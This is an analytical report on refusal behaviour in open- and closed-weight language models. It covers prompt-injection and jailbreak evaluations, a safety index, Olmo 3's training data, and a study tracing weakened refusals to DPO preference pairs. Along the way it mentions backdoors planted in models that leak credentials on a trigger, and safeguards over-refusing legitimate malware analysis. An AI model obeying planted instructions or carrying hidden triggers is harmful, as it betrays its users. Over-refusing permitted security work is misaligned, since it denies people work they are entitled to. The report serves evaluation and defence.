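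GLM-5.2 did much better on a later CAISI test. The agent worked in a simulated office, and CAISI hid attacks in its emails, calendar events and documents. For each combination of harmful task and hiding place, CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public attacks. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model, but only for one harmful task and one hiding place. In that search, GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models.

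GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack and refused none of the exploit tasks in the same evaluation. Resisting a planted instruction depends on detecting that it did not come from the user, even when it looks harmless, while refusing a user's request depends on detecting harm. Training examples that teach one behaviour may therefore do little to teach the other.

Recent scores still vary widely. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker of agent risks that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Planted instructions succeeded against NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time and against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time.

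The Gemini figure allows up to 15 attacks per case. If the Nemotron figure does too, it doesn't mean that nearly every attack worked. With independent attacks that each succeed with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is:

$$
P(\text{compromised}) = 1-(1-p)^{15}
$$

If the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts is 94.3%, the chance of success on each attempt is about 17%. For Gemini, the same calculation gives about 0.16%. These figures are rough because real attacks are not independent, and a model vulnerable to one is often vulnerable to similar ones. They still show why a success rate over 15 attempts isn't comparable to a rate from a single attempt.

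### Malicious requests to DeepSeek and Kimi

CAISI also tested direct, overtly malicious requests using a common technique for bypassing safeguards. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the US reference models. As with GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their downloaded parameters, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The four US models in the evaluation included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight. TechRepublic gives a range of 5 to 12% for the US models, so if gpt-oss was included in this test, it responded to about as few malicious requests as the closed models did.

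CAISI's duties include comparing American AI with that of US adversaries, and the Commerce Secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof of American dominance. This is a reason to look for tests by other evaluators, though it doesn't make CAISI's measurements wrong.

Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark gives a less clear-cut ranking. The table shows some of the scores that the Future of Life Institute (2025) collected that November. The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

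| Model | Weights | HarmBench | XSTest | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | Closed | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

Llama 4 Maverick matched Gemini 2.5 Pro on HarmBench, and DeepSeek R1 did slightly better than Grok-4. The two best models were closed, but not every closed model scored well. Much of the variation is lost in the average across the five tests. R1 scored below 0.5 on HarmBench and still averaged 0.87, because most models scored above 0.9 on the other four.

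Developers have since replaced all six models. The cloud company Ubicloud reports that open models now match its closed baseline on standard tests, including HarmBench and StrongREJECT.

The government evaluations of Moonshot AI's Kimi models contain less about refusal. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 for capability and for agreement with Chinese government talking points, but published nothing on malicious requests or hijacking. In July 2026 it tested the newer Kimi K3 with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. The institutes had switched off the closed US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results don't show whether K3 refuses less than those models in public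 use.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index in December 2026 with *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines adapted versions of four public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with one the company built, which tests whether models still refuse when requests use common techniques for getting around safeguards.

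The score combines the percentage of harmful requests a model refuses with the percentage of harmless requests of the same type that it answers, and gives refusals more weight. For illustration, suppose it is an ordinary weighted average:

$$
S = wR + (1-w)C
$$

Here $R$ is the refusal rate on harmful requests, $C$ is the rate of answering harmless ones, and $w$ is the weight on refusals. The invented model A refuses everything, and model D answers nearly everything. With equal weights, they score 50 and 52.5. With $w = 2/3$, they score 67 and 37. Model C, which refused 90% of the harmful requests and answered 96% of the harmless ones, scores 92 at that weight. Model B refused 95% and answered 60%, so it would outscore model C only if $w$ were above 0.88. The choice of weight therefore matters most for models that refuse or answer nearly everything.

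Artificial Analysis limited the first version of its index to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This avoids arguments about what a model should refuse, but it leaves out much of the dual-use work, where a low refusal rate is hardest to judge. Artificial Analysis plans to add malicious tool calls in a future version. GLM-5.2's results show that a model that refuses malicious requests in chat may still carry out offensive work as an agent, so the index is weak evidence of how models behave as agents.

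The company tests closed models through their developers' interfaces and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, much as CAISI did. It also distinguishes refusals by the model from refusals by the interface. If a provider's filter blocks 60 of 100 harmful requests and the model refuses 20 of the other 40, a user sees 80 refusals, but only 20 came from the model.

Ubicloud deals with this by leaving blocked requests out of the calculation and reporting them separately. In the example, the model's refusal rate would be 20 out of 40, or 50%. That may be too low, because a filter tends to catch the most blatant requests, which the model would probably have refused as well. If it would have refused all 60 blocked requests, its true rate is 80%. Finding the true rate requires testing the model without the filter, which outsiders can do with an open-weight model but usually not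 with a closed one.

### Inferring training data from a score

Released models differ in pretraining, size, post-training, system prompt and hosting all at once. Any of these can change a refusal rate, as the system prompt did for Llama 2 70B on XSTest.

Companies that host open-weight models can also change how the models behave by storing the parameters at lower precision, limiting the length of responses or introducing bugs. For its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), Artificial Analysis compared 103 hosted versions of six open-weight models with copies it ran itself. Of the hosted versions, 24 scored significantly lower on a combined measure of tool calling, scientific reasoning and recall from long texts. The index does not measure refusal, but a fault that disrupts tool calls could make an agent look safer by stopping it from completing harmful tasks.

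Even with the same prompt and hosting, one score can have several explanations. GLM-5.2's lack of refusals on the exploit tasks could mean that Z.ai's refusal examples covered only chat and the refusals did not carry over to tool use. Or Z.ai may have taught the model to refuse such tasks, and later training on successful tool use may have removed that behaviour. The invented figures below show how often the model would refuse the tasks at each training stage under the two explanations.

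| Checkpoint | Refusal examples covered only chat | Later training removed the refusals |
|---|---:|---:|
| After SFT | 0% | 70% |
| After preference training | 0% | 75% |
| After RL with tools | 0% | 0% |

Both explanations are plausible. Written refusals carried over only partly to tool calls in Nawal and colleagues' training test, and ordinary coding demonstrations removed most of Llama's refusals of harmful code tasks in Hahm and colleagues' experiments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the next version, GLM-5.3, to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. If GLM-5.2 had similar training, that could have weakened its refusals. But RL does not always have this effect, since Kang and colleagues' computer-use agent kept most of its safe behaviour through RL on harmless tasks.

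The two explanations call for different remedies. If the refusal examples covered only chat, Z.ai could add examples that involve tools. If later training removed the refusals, adding more examples at the start might achieve little, and Z.ai would need to include harmful tasks in the RL stage and reward the model for declining them. An outsider who has only the final parameters can see only the last row of the table, which is the same under both explanations.

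A low refusal rate could also come from a developer's decision to allow security research, or from the general tendency to act first that Plaut found in 19 open-weight models. Comparing models from one developer removes some differences, but developers usually change many parts of training at once between versions.

### Misuse and defence

The misuse risk from a low refusal rate depends on what the model can do. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. It warns that today's most advanced cyber capabilities may become available without the same safeguards. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of 10 attempts. However, the network had no active defenders, and its builders had included a path for the attacker to follow.

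Refusal training gives limited protection against someone determined to misuse an open-weight model, because they can modify it to remove its refusals. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for those with their refusals removed, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

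Default behaviour still matters for everyone who runs the model as released. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter argues that a company that self-hosts an open-weight model needs to know that the model behaves reasonably by default. Such a company does not want to remove the safeguards, but its users may send harmful requests and its agents may read planted instructions.

Hugging Face also had reason to want a model that would not refuse. When it investigated a July 2026 break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, misclassified its reverse engineering as an attempted exploit and blocked it. The company used open-weight models to help instead. Students in the cyber-defence competition that Campbell analysed had similar trouble with malware analysis. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports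 that the security firm Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for cybersecurity work at close to frontier level.

Hugging Face's experience is a single case, and it is unclear from the account whether the Claude models refused the requests or a separate filter blocked them. Anthropic could let approved investigators through a filter without retraining the models. If the models themselves refused, the refusal examples in their training data may have led them to refuse requests that showed signs of an attack, regardless of who sent them.

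More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to ban open-weight models. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that openness helps people find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic, which like the signatories has a commercial interest in the question, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder.

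As a compromise, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 first and delayed the public release of the parameters by two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls. This gives those partners a short head start on attackers. After the release, Z.ai can no longer decide who uses the model or whether they keep its safeguards.

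## What developers publish about their training data

The outside tests of GLM-5.2 couldn't show whether its refusal training never covered tools or whether later training removed the refusals. A developer's records of what went into each training stage can sometimes settle such a question. These records range from a few paragraphs in a model card to the complete data. The records for Olmo 3 are among the fullest and include its training logs, which Ettinger and colleagues released.

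### Refusal examples in Olmo 3's data

Olmo 3's post-training data, called Dolci, has separate sets for each training stage of the Think and Instruct models. The safety prompts come from WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix (the data used to train the WildGuard classifier) and CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline for various reasons, some unrelated to harm. The table shows totals of the published counts.

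| Dataset | Safety prompts | All prompts | Where the responses come from |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Think SFT, 7B | 89,642 | 2,268,468 | DeepSeek R1 for the safety prompts |
| Think DPO | 11,881 | 200,000 | A large and a very small Qwen 3 model |
| Think RL | No safety category | 104,869 | The model's own attempts |
| Instruct SFT | 110,295 | 2,152,112 | Several models, including GPT-4.1 |
| Instruct DPO | 26,671 | 259,922 | Several models, including both Qwen 3 models |
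| Instruct RL | No safety category | 171,950 | The model's own attempts |

Safety prompts make up 4 to 10% of the SFT and DPO sets. Some are harmless prompts from WildJailbreak that resemble harmful ones, so not all of them train the model to refuse.

The source of the responses may matter more than the number of prompts. For the Think models, Ettinger and colleagues reused safety prompts from Tülu 3 but had DeepSeek R1 write new reasoning and answers. R1's low HarmBench score suggests that it was a poor source of refusal examples. The researchers removed examples with unclear licences, unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition or signs of Chinese political values. None of these filters checks whether R1 declined a harmful request, and the domain-specific accuracy filter removed nothing from the three safety datasets.

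The published scores are consistent with a problem in R1's responses. The 32-billion-parameter Think model trained on about 40,000 WildJailbreak prompts, yet its three scores on harmful WildJailbreak prompts are 17.6, 17.5 and 25.6. If higher is safer, as in the overall safety score, the model handled at best about a quarter of the prompts safely. Jiang and colleagues' much older 7-billion-parameter model, trained on WildJailbreak's original responses, rarely complied with disguised harmful requests. The two models differ in many other ways, including the written reasoning, so the comparison doesn't prove that R1's responses were at fault. The data are public, so anyone can count how many of R1's responses are refusals.

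The Instruct models provide a second comparison. Ettinger and colleagues started the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and gave it another round of SFT, with safety prompts from the same three sources. Its safety score rose from 65.8 to 89.5. The second round used different responses and more safety prompts, and it taught the model to answer without writing out its reasoning. Any of these changes could have caused the rise.

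### Tool-use examples in Olmo 3's data

Dolci's SFT data for the Instruct models include 227,579 tool-use prompts, about 11% of the total. Most come from SimFC, a set of 200,000 simulated records in which GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 generated the user's requests, the agent's tool calls and the tools' outputs. SimFC covers 42,600 different functions. Two smaller sets use real tools. One has 22,600 records of answering questions about scientific papers, and the other has 6,600 records of searching the web.

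SimFC includes records in which the agent refuses because it lacks a suitable tool or enough information. An agent trained on them might learn to ask for missing details, which the released models in Plaut's experiments seldom did. The documentation describes no tool-use records in which an agent refuses because the task is harmful. The web-search records resemble the demonstrations that weakened refusal in Hahm and colleagues' agents. They show an agent working through an ordinary task, and the researchers who compiled them discarded those that ended in a wrong answer when they could check it.

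Olmo 3 Instruct's training data therefore comes close to matching one of the two explanations proposed for GLM-5.2, that refusal examples cover only chat. Based on the experiments described earlier, its refusals should carry over only partly to tool use. The published results can't confirm this because all three of its tool tests measure skill: choosing the right function, answering questions about papers, and finding facts on the web.

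An outsider could run AgentHarm on the checkpoints from each stage. Improvements in tool use would confound the results less than in many of the experiments on agents, because the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's function-calling score changed little between stages (57.0 after SFT, 58.6 after DPO and 58.8 after RL). A large change in completed harmful tasks between those checkpoints would probably reflect a change in refusal.

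### Safety scores after each stage

Ettinger and colleagues report an overall safety score for each checkpoint, with higher scores being safer. The main results have columns for SFT, DPO and final, which is the model after RL. The 32-billion-parameter Think model has two final versions. The researchers trained the first for 750 steps of RL, then continued the same run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

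| Model | SFT | DPO | RL | Longer RL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Think, 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| Think, 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | – |
| Instruct, 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | – |
| Instruct, 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 | – |

The three WildJailbreak scores quoted above fit this order, with almost no change at DPO and a rise at RL. The same model's WildGuardTest scores of 86.3, 86.5 and 89.4 also fit it.

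These scores help locate a change but don't identify the examples that caused it. The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model lost 3.2 points at DPO, when about one preference pair in ten concerned safety. The loss could have come from those pairs or from the other 233,000. For example, the researchers removed chat pairs whose responses differed greatly in length, to discourage long answers. Refusals are usually short, so this filtering could also affect how often a model refuses.

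DPO lowered the safety score of the larger Instruct model and slightly raised that of the smaller one, although both drew on the same preference data. The researchers also chose each checkpoint from several runs with different learning rates and amounts of data, partly by trying the models out informally. The 32-billion-parameter Think model's SFT checkpoint is an average of two such runs. Differences in scores between stages therefore partly reflect these choices.

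Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Ettinger and colleagues measured how much scores vary between repeated evaluations on 14 benchmarks, but none of them measures safety. Repeated evaluations of one model would also not show the variation between training runs that Chang and colleagues found.

### The unexplained gain from longer RL

The largest change after SFT, and the hardest to explain, is a 14.8-point rise in the Think model's safety score between 750 and 2,300 steps of RL. The RL data had no safety category. Ettinger and colleagues don't discuss this rise. They discuss the gains in mathematics, reasoning and instruction following, and write that most other benchmarks stayed largely unchanged, apart from a chat test that fell.

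One possible cause is in the general chat category, which includes 7,129 prompts sampled from Tülu 3's SFT data. About 12% of that SFT data concerned safety, so a random sample of this size would contain about 840 safety prompts. The researchers describe filtering the sample by difficulty and removing mathematics and code, but they don't mention removing safety prompts. During RL, an LLM judge compares an attempt with a reference answer where one exists. If the reference answer is a refusal, the judge would tend to reward refusing.

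This is only a hypothesis, and the filtering may have removed most such prompts. Counting the safety prompts in the released RL data would show whether the explanation is possible. If it is, repeating the run without those prompts would test it.

The second step is expensive. The researchers used 224 GPUs for this model's RL and report that each RL step typically took about 1,000 seconds. At their assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, 2,300 steps would cost roughly $290,000. They also report that one pass through the RL data with a smaller model took seven days on five machines, which would cost about $13,000 if each machine has eight GPUs. Three such runs with the prompts and three without would cost about $81,000, but a smaller model might not show the same effect.

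To choose their SFT mixes, Ettinger and colleagues ran smaller experiments in which they started from 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 from one category at a time. Adding safety data raised the average score from 39.2 to 40.9 in the Think experiments and lowered it from 29.0 to 27.0 in the Instruct ones, the lowest average for any category they added. These averages cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, chat and instruction following. The published tables for these experiments include no refusal scores, so they don't show how the safety data affected refusal.

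### What each kind of disclosure can answer

The next table compares Olmo 3 with gpt-oss, for which OpenAI published the weights and a model card.

| Item | Olmo 3 | gpt-oss | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Yes | How does the model behave now? |
| Report or model card | Yes | Yes | What does the developer say it did? |
| Description of safety data | Sources and counts | Methods, without counts | What was the training meant to cover? |
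| Post-training data | Yes | No | Which examples could have caused a behaviour? |
| Checkpoints from each stage | Yes | No | When did the behaviour change? |
| Training code | Yes | No | Does the change recur without those examples? |
| Refusal results | Each stage | Final models | How did the developer's own tests turn out? |
| Agent results | Tool skill at each stage | Tool skill and hacking ability | Can the model do the task if it doesn't refuse? |

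According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and taught refusal by training the models to reason about safety policies. This description doesn't show whether the refusal training covered tool use, or how many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones it included.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 falls between the two. NVIDIA committed to releasing the model's weights, training software and recipes, along with all the data it has the right to redistribute. Outsiders can therefore inspect many of the examples, but they can't rule out that a behaviour came from data NVIDIA held back.

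Researchers at the security company F5, quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), found that developers of Chinese models mostly do not disclose their training data. They add that a developer could include specific fine-tuning for reasons outsiders can't see. Outsiders can therefore measure refusal in Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models but can't trace its source.

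Descriptions without numbers also hold back research on safer training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems, several of them about removing harmful material from training data. In some experiments, removing this material greatly reduced what a model knew about biological weapons, but a test of one filtering method on gpt-oss found the method ineffective. Casper and colleagues couldn't compare such results precisely, partly because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed or how much computing the filtering took.

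Their review suggests that removing whole fields of science from the data gives protection that survives later tampering better than removing examples of simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or answering harmful requests. If so, a pretraining filter would do little to make refusal durable, and a model card that describes only the filter would omit much of what matters for refusal.

No one can predict a model's behaviour even from complete training data. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether dangerous abilities can emerge from filtered data. Olmo 3's records also don't cover the training data of the models that wrote its examples. An outsider can read every refusal that R1 wrote for the Think models, but can't tell from Dolci why R1 refused one request and answered another, because that depends on DeepSeek's data.

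### The transparency index and the EU summary

Two efforts to get developers to disclose more about their models include training data, but neither covers it in enough detail to explain why a model refuses requests. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least.

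The index compares how open companies are about where their data came from and how they processed it. It scores what each company discloses, and a company can earn a point for describing its synthetic data even if the description doesn't separate refusals from other examples. A high score therefore doesn't mean that outsiders can connect a model's refusals to its data.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including openly released ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary covers every stage of training, including post-training. Providers have to name large public datasets, list the web domains they scraped most, and state whether they used customers' data or text generated by other models. One main purpose of the summary is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights.

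Developers using the template report the amount of text in wide bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT used 3.4 billion tokens and the base model's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion, so both fall in that band. A summary might show that a developer trained on WildJailbreak, or that another company's model wrote many of the examples. The developer would not have to disclose the number of refusals, the harmless requests paired with them, or the tools in the agentic data.

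### Guidance for companies that run open-weight models

Companies that use these models have to decide what to trust without most of this information. In October 2026, NVIDIA and Microsoft published *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*, which sorts the risks into five categories and 30 narrower types. Help Net Security reports that the paper advises companies to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves. A cryptographic signature can confirm that the file a company downloaded is the one the developer released. Without a signature, the company should record the file's integrity as an open risk.

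The reason for this order is that tests can miss deliberate changes. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to plant hidden behaviour in Qwen2.5 7B. When the model ran as a coding agent and encountered a specific trigger, it disclosed the project's credentials. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a similar backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. An ordinary refusal test is unlikely to include such a trigger. According to the guidance, fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can also weaken its safeguards without reducing its performance on tasks.

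A signature identifies a model file but doesn't show what data the developer trained the model on. A correctly signed model may have been trained without any refusal examples that involve tools, or may have learned hidden behaviour before its release. A company that wants to know why its agent refuses, or fails to refuse, therefore needs both provenance information and disclosure of the training data.

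The guidance recommends that companies monitor for new variants and forms of misuse, and add controls they can update quickly, such as filters, access limits and human oversight. In December 2026, NVIDIA followed the guidance with Model Risk Bench, a set of risk definitions, tests and post-training methods developed with Microsoft and other companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), Artificial Analysis has built the same list of risks into its Safety Index, and Scale AI chose the targets for its Nemotron training from that list.

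Shared definitions make it easier to compare models and repeat tests. But NVIDIA now makes open-weight models, helps to define their risks and supplies tests for them, so results from developers outside the group would be useful. For example, NVIDIA reports that one of its earlier safety recipes raised an open-weight model's content safety from 88% to 94%, which halves the failures. One of the two tests behind this claim used NVIDIA's own test set and judge model, while the other used WildGuardTest and the WildGuard classifier. The percentages also don't show whether the model refused more harmless requests afterwards.

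### Reasons for withholding data

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for not describing how it built its dataset or trained the model. The competitive argument is that good data are expensive to make and easy to copy, so a rival with the full post-training set could skip much of the work. This argument is strongest for companies that earn their money from the model itself. The Allen Institute for AI is a nonprofit, and NVIDIA sells the chips that other developers train on, so their openness doesn't show that OpenAI or Moonshot could publish everything without much harm to their business.

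Developers have less reason to keep refusal data private than the rest of their training data. Safety prompts were about 4% of Olmo 3 Think's SFT data, and they reveal little about how to train a model in mathematics or coding. A developer could release only the refusal data, or at least its categories, counts and a random sample. This would show whether the refusals covered tools, but not whether other data weakened them.

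Legal risk is a second reason for developers to withhold training data. A developer may have permission to train on a dataset but not to republish it, and NVIDIA limits its Nemotron 3 releases to data it has the right to republish. A detailed list of sources also makes it easier for copyright holders to sue. Ettinger and colleagues dealt with these problems by leaving out material with non-commercial or unclear licences, as well as one set of user conversations whose origin was doubtful. This leaves less data to choose from. Developers who cannot accept that restriction could still publish statistics, or let an independent researcher inspect the data under a confidentiality agreement, though others could not then repeat the analysis.

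The safety argument for withholding data is strongest for dangerous answers. A set of preference pairs may include a working answer to a harmful request as the rejected response, which someone could misuse if it were published. Even the prompts might help attackers by showing which kinds of request the training missed. But WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix are already public, and someone with a model's weights can remove its refusals without seeing the original data. Secrecy about ordinary refusal examples therefore protects an open-weight model less than a closed one. Developers can also leave out the dangerous responses while publishing the refusals and the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

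Casper and colleagues argue that managing the risks of open-weight models will require openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights. They don't include documentation in their list of technical problems, but some of those problems are hard to study without it. Open data also helps developers find their mistakes, because other people can look for them.

### Errors in published documentation

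Complete documentation can still contain errors. Ettinger and colleagues give the 32-billion-parameter Think model's score on an instruction-following test after DPO as 80.6 in one table and 82.3 in another. K2-V2, another developer's model, scores 85.3 on the same test in one table and 68.7 in another. These scores don't measure safety, but the 16.6-point difference for K2-V2 is larger than the unexplained rise in Olmo 3.1's safety score.

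Category labels can also mislead. RL data can contain harmful requests even when no category is labeled safety, as the Tülu 3 chat prompts show. A safety label also doesn't guarantee that the responses are safe, and researchers have since found faults in both Dolci and the data for OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor. Outsiders can check Olmo 3's labels against the examples themselves, but when a developer publishes only a model card, they have to trust its description.

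## Tracing changes in refusal to training examples

Reading a public dataset can reveal faulty refusal examples, but it can't show whether those examples changed the model. Data attribution methods estimate which training examples caused a behaviour. Removing examples one at a time and retraining after each removal is impractical with hundreds of thousands of examples, so researchers rank them with an estimate that needs less compute, then retrain without the highest-ranked ones to see whether the behaviour changes.

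### A weakness that appeared during DPO

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, applied this approach to OLMo 2 7B. After SFT, the model refused certain harmful requests whether or not they came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. After DPO, it still refused the plain requests but sometimes complied when the instruction was present. In an example from Goodfire's web version of the paper, the request was for a message spreading false information about a competitor. The DPO model never complied with the plain request but complied 95% of the time when a word limit was added.

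Most requests had a much smaller effect. Xiao and Aranguri took 120 requests of this form from a large collection of real conversations and sampled 100 responses to each. GPT-5-mini scored each response for harm from 0 to 100, and scores above 50 counted as harmful. The SFT model gave almost no harmful responses, while the DPO model gave them 7.6% of the time. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the rate after DPO was 25%.

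A person relabelled 500 responses, half of which GPT-5-mini had labelled harmful and half safe, and agreed with 90.6% of its labels. The agreement rate doesn't show how many of the 47 disagreements were in each half. GPT-5-mini labelled over 90% of the DPO model's responses safe, so if 5% of those were actually harmful, the true rate of harmful responses would be more than 4 percentage points higher than the measured rate. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing versions of the model than as absolute rates.

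The DPO dataset contains 378,341 preference pairs. Its developers built them much as they did for Tülu 3, with GPT-4o grading responses from 20 language models. If the rubric again left out harm, a harmful answer that kept to a word limit could easily have scored higher than a refusal.

### Turning responses and pairs into vectors

The method represents both the change in behaviour and each preference pair as a direction in the model's activations. Let $\bar a(p,r)$ be the average activation at one layer over the tokens of response $r$ to prompt $p$. Xiao and Aranguri calculated every such average with the SFT checkpoint, including those for responses that other models had written. They then took two differences:

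$$
v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar a(p, r_{\text{DPO}}) - \bar a(p, r_{\text{SFT}}), \qquad v_{\text{pair}} = \bar a(p_d, r^{+}) - \bar a(p_d, r^{-})
$$

Here $r_{\text{DPO}}$ and $r_{\text{SFT}}$ are the two checkpoints' responses to the same test prompt. $p_d$ is the prompt of a training pair, with preferred response $r^{+}$ and rejected response $r^{-}$. The first vector describes how the model's responses changed, and the second describes the direction in which the pair pushes the model. The pair's score is the cosine similarity between them:

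$$
\text{score} = \frac{v_{\text{behaviour}} \cdot v_{\text{pair}}}{\lVert v_{\text{behaviour}}\rVert\,\lVert v_{\text{pair}}\rVert}
$$

Suppose activations had only two dimensions instead of several thousand. If the average is (4, 2) for the DPO model's harmful answer and (1, 3) for the SFT model's refusal, the behaviour vector is (3, −1). Three invented pairs would score as follows:

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Pair vector | Score |
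|---|---|---|---:|
| Complies with a harmful request: (5, 1) | Refuses: (1, 2) | (4, −1) | 0.997 |
| Refuses a harmful request: (1, 4) | Complies: (3, 2) | (−2, 2) | −0.894 |
| Longer soup recipe: (3, 5) | Shorter soup recipe: (2, 2) | (1, 3) | 0 |

The first pair pushes the model in almost the same direction as the observed change, so it may have contributed to that change. The second pushes against the change, and the third appears unrelated to it. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so a pair vector of (0.4, −0.1) would also score 0.997, even though the model's internal representations of its two responses differ much less.

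A single prompt would give a noisy behaviour vector. Xiao and Aranguri therefore generated 8,000 harmful prompts and kept the 150 that drew harmful responses only from the DPO model and only when a formatting instruction was present. They averaged the 150 vectors at layer 20. To check that the average captured the right behaviour, they added it to the SFT model's activations. Harmful responses rose from 0% to 29% on requests with formatting instructions and hardly changed on requests without them. This suggests that the vector represents the specific weakness to formatting instructions rather than harmfulness in general.

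In the highest-ranked pairs, which scored about 0.59, the preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected response refused. The preferred response refused in the lowest-ranked pairs, which had scores down to −0.63.

Xiao and Aranguri describe the top pairs as mislabelled, but this is debatable for some of them. One asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and another closely matching pair asked for a mock-medieval insult, which many developers would want a model to write. In one of the five lowest-ranked pairs, the preferred response refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show, which looks like over-refusal. The ranking therefore separates compliance from refusal better than it identifies mislabelled pairs.

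### Retraining on the changed data

A high score only shows that a pair resembles the change in behaviour. Two pairs might both involve insults, for example, but only one might affect whether the model refuses. To test directly whether the highly ranked pairs caused the change, Xiao and Aranguri altered them and repeated DPO from the same SFT checkpoint. They did the same with equal numbers of random pairs to show how much of any improvement came from the choice of pairs.

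They compared their ranking with two others. The first ranked pairs by the difference in toxicity between their two responses, as scored by an LLM judge. The second, adapted from a method called LESS, ranked pairs by how closely their gradients resembled those from examples that taught the harmful behaviour. A gradient describes how training on an example would change the model's parameters.

The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after retraining. Without any change to the data, it was 7.63%.

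| Change to the data | Random pairs | Gradient ranking | LLM judge ranking | Behaviour vector ranking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3,000 pairs removed | 6.78 | 3.75 | 3.48 | 5.13 |
| 12,000 pairs removed | 8.18 | 3.10 | 3.90 | 3.30 |
| 30,000 pairs removed | 6.67 | 5.78 | 3.61 | 2.86 |
| 3,000 pairs swapped | 7.68 | 6.71 | 6.89 | 6.38 |
| 12,000 pairs swapped | 5.16 | 2.57 | 4.63 | 6.33 |
| 30,000 pairs swapped | 4.96 | 2.51 | 3.73 | 1.66 |

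Removing the 30,000 pairs that best matched the behaviour vector, about 8% of the dataset, cut harmful responses by 63%, while removing 30,000 random pairs made little difference. Keeping the best-matching pairs but swapping their preferred and rejected responses cut harmful responses by 78%.

The behaviour vector's advantage over the other rankings is less certain. When the researchers removed 3,000 pairs, the LLM judge and gradient rankings both beat the vector. The gradient ranking also did much better than the vector when 12,000 pairs were swapped. At 30,000 removals, the vector beat the LLM judge by only 0.75 percentage points, while the three runs with random removals differed by up to 1.5 points. The published margins of error, at most half a point, don't include variation between training runs. They are also about as narrow as 12,000 independent responses would give, but responses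 to the same prompt tend to be similar.

Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the gradient ranking does worse when they remove many pairs because gradients measure the effect of small changes and become noisy for less similar pairs. This would fit the rise in harmful responses from 3.10% with 12,000 pairs removed to 5.78% with 30,000 removed. But swapping 30,000 pairs chosen by the same ranking gave 2.51%, so poor ranking can't be the whole explanation.

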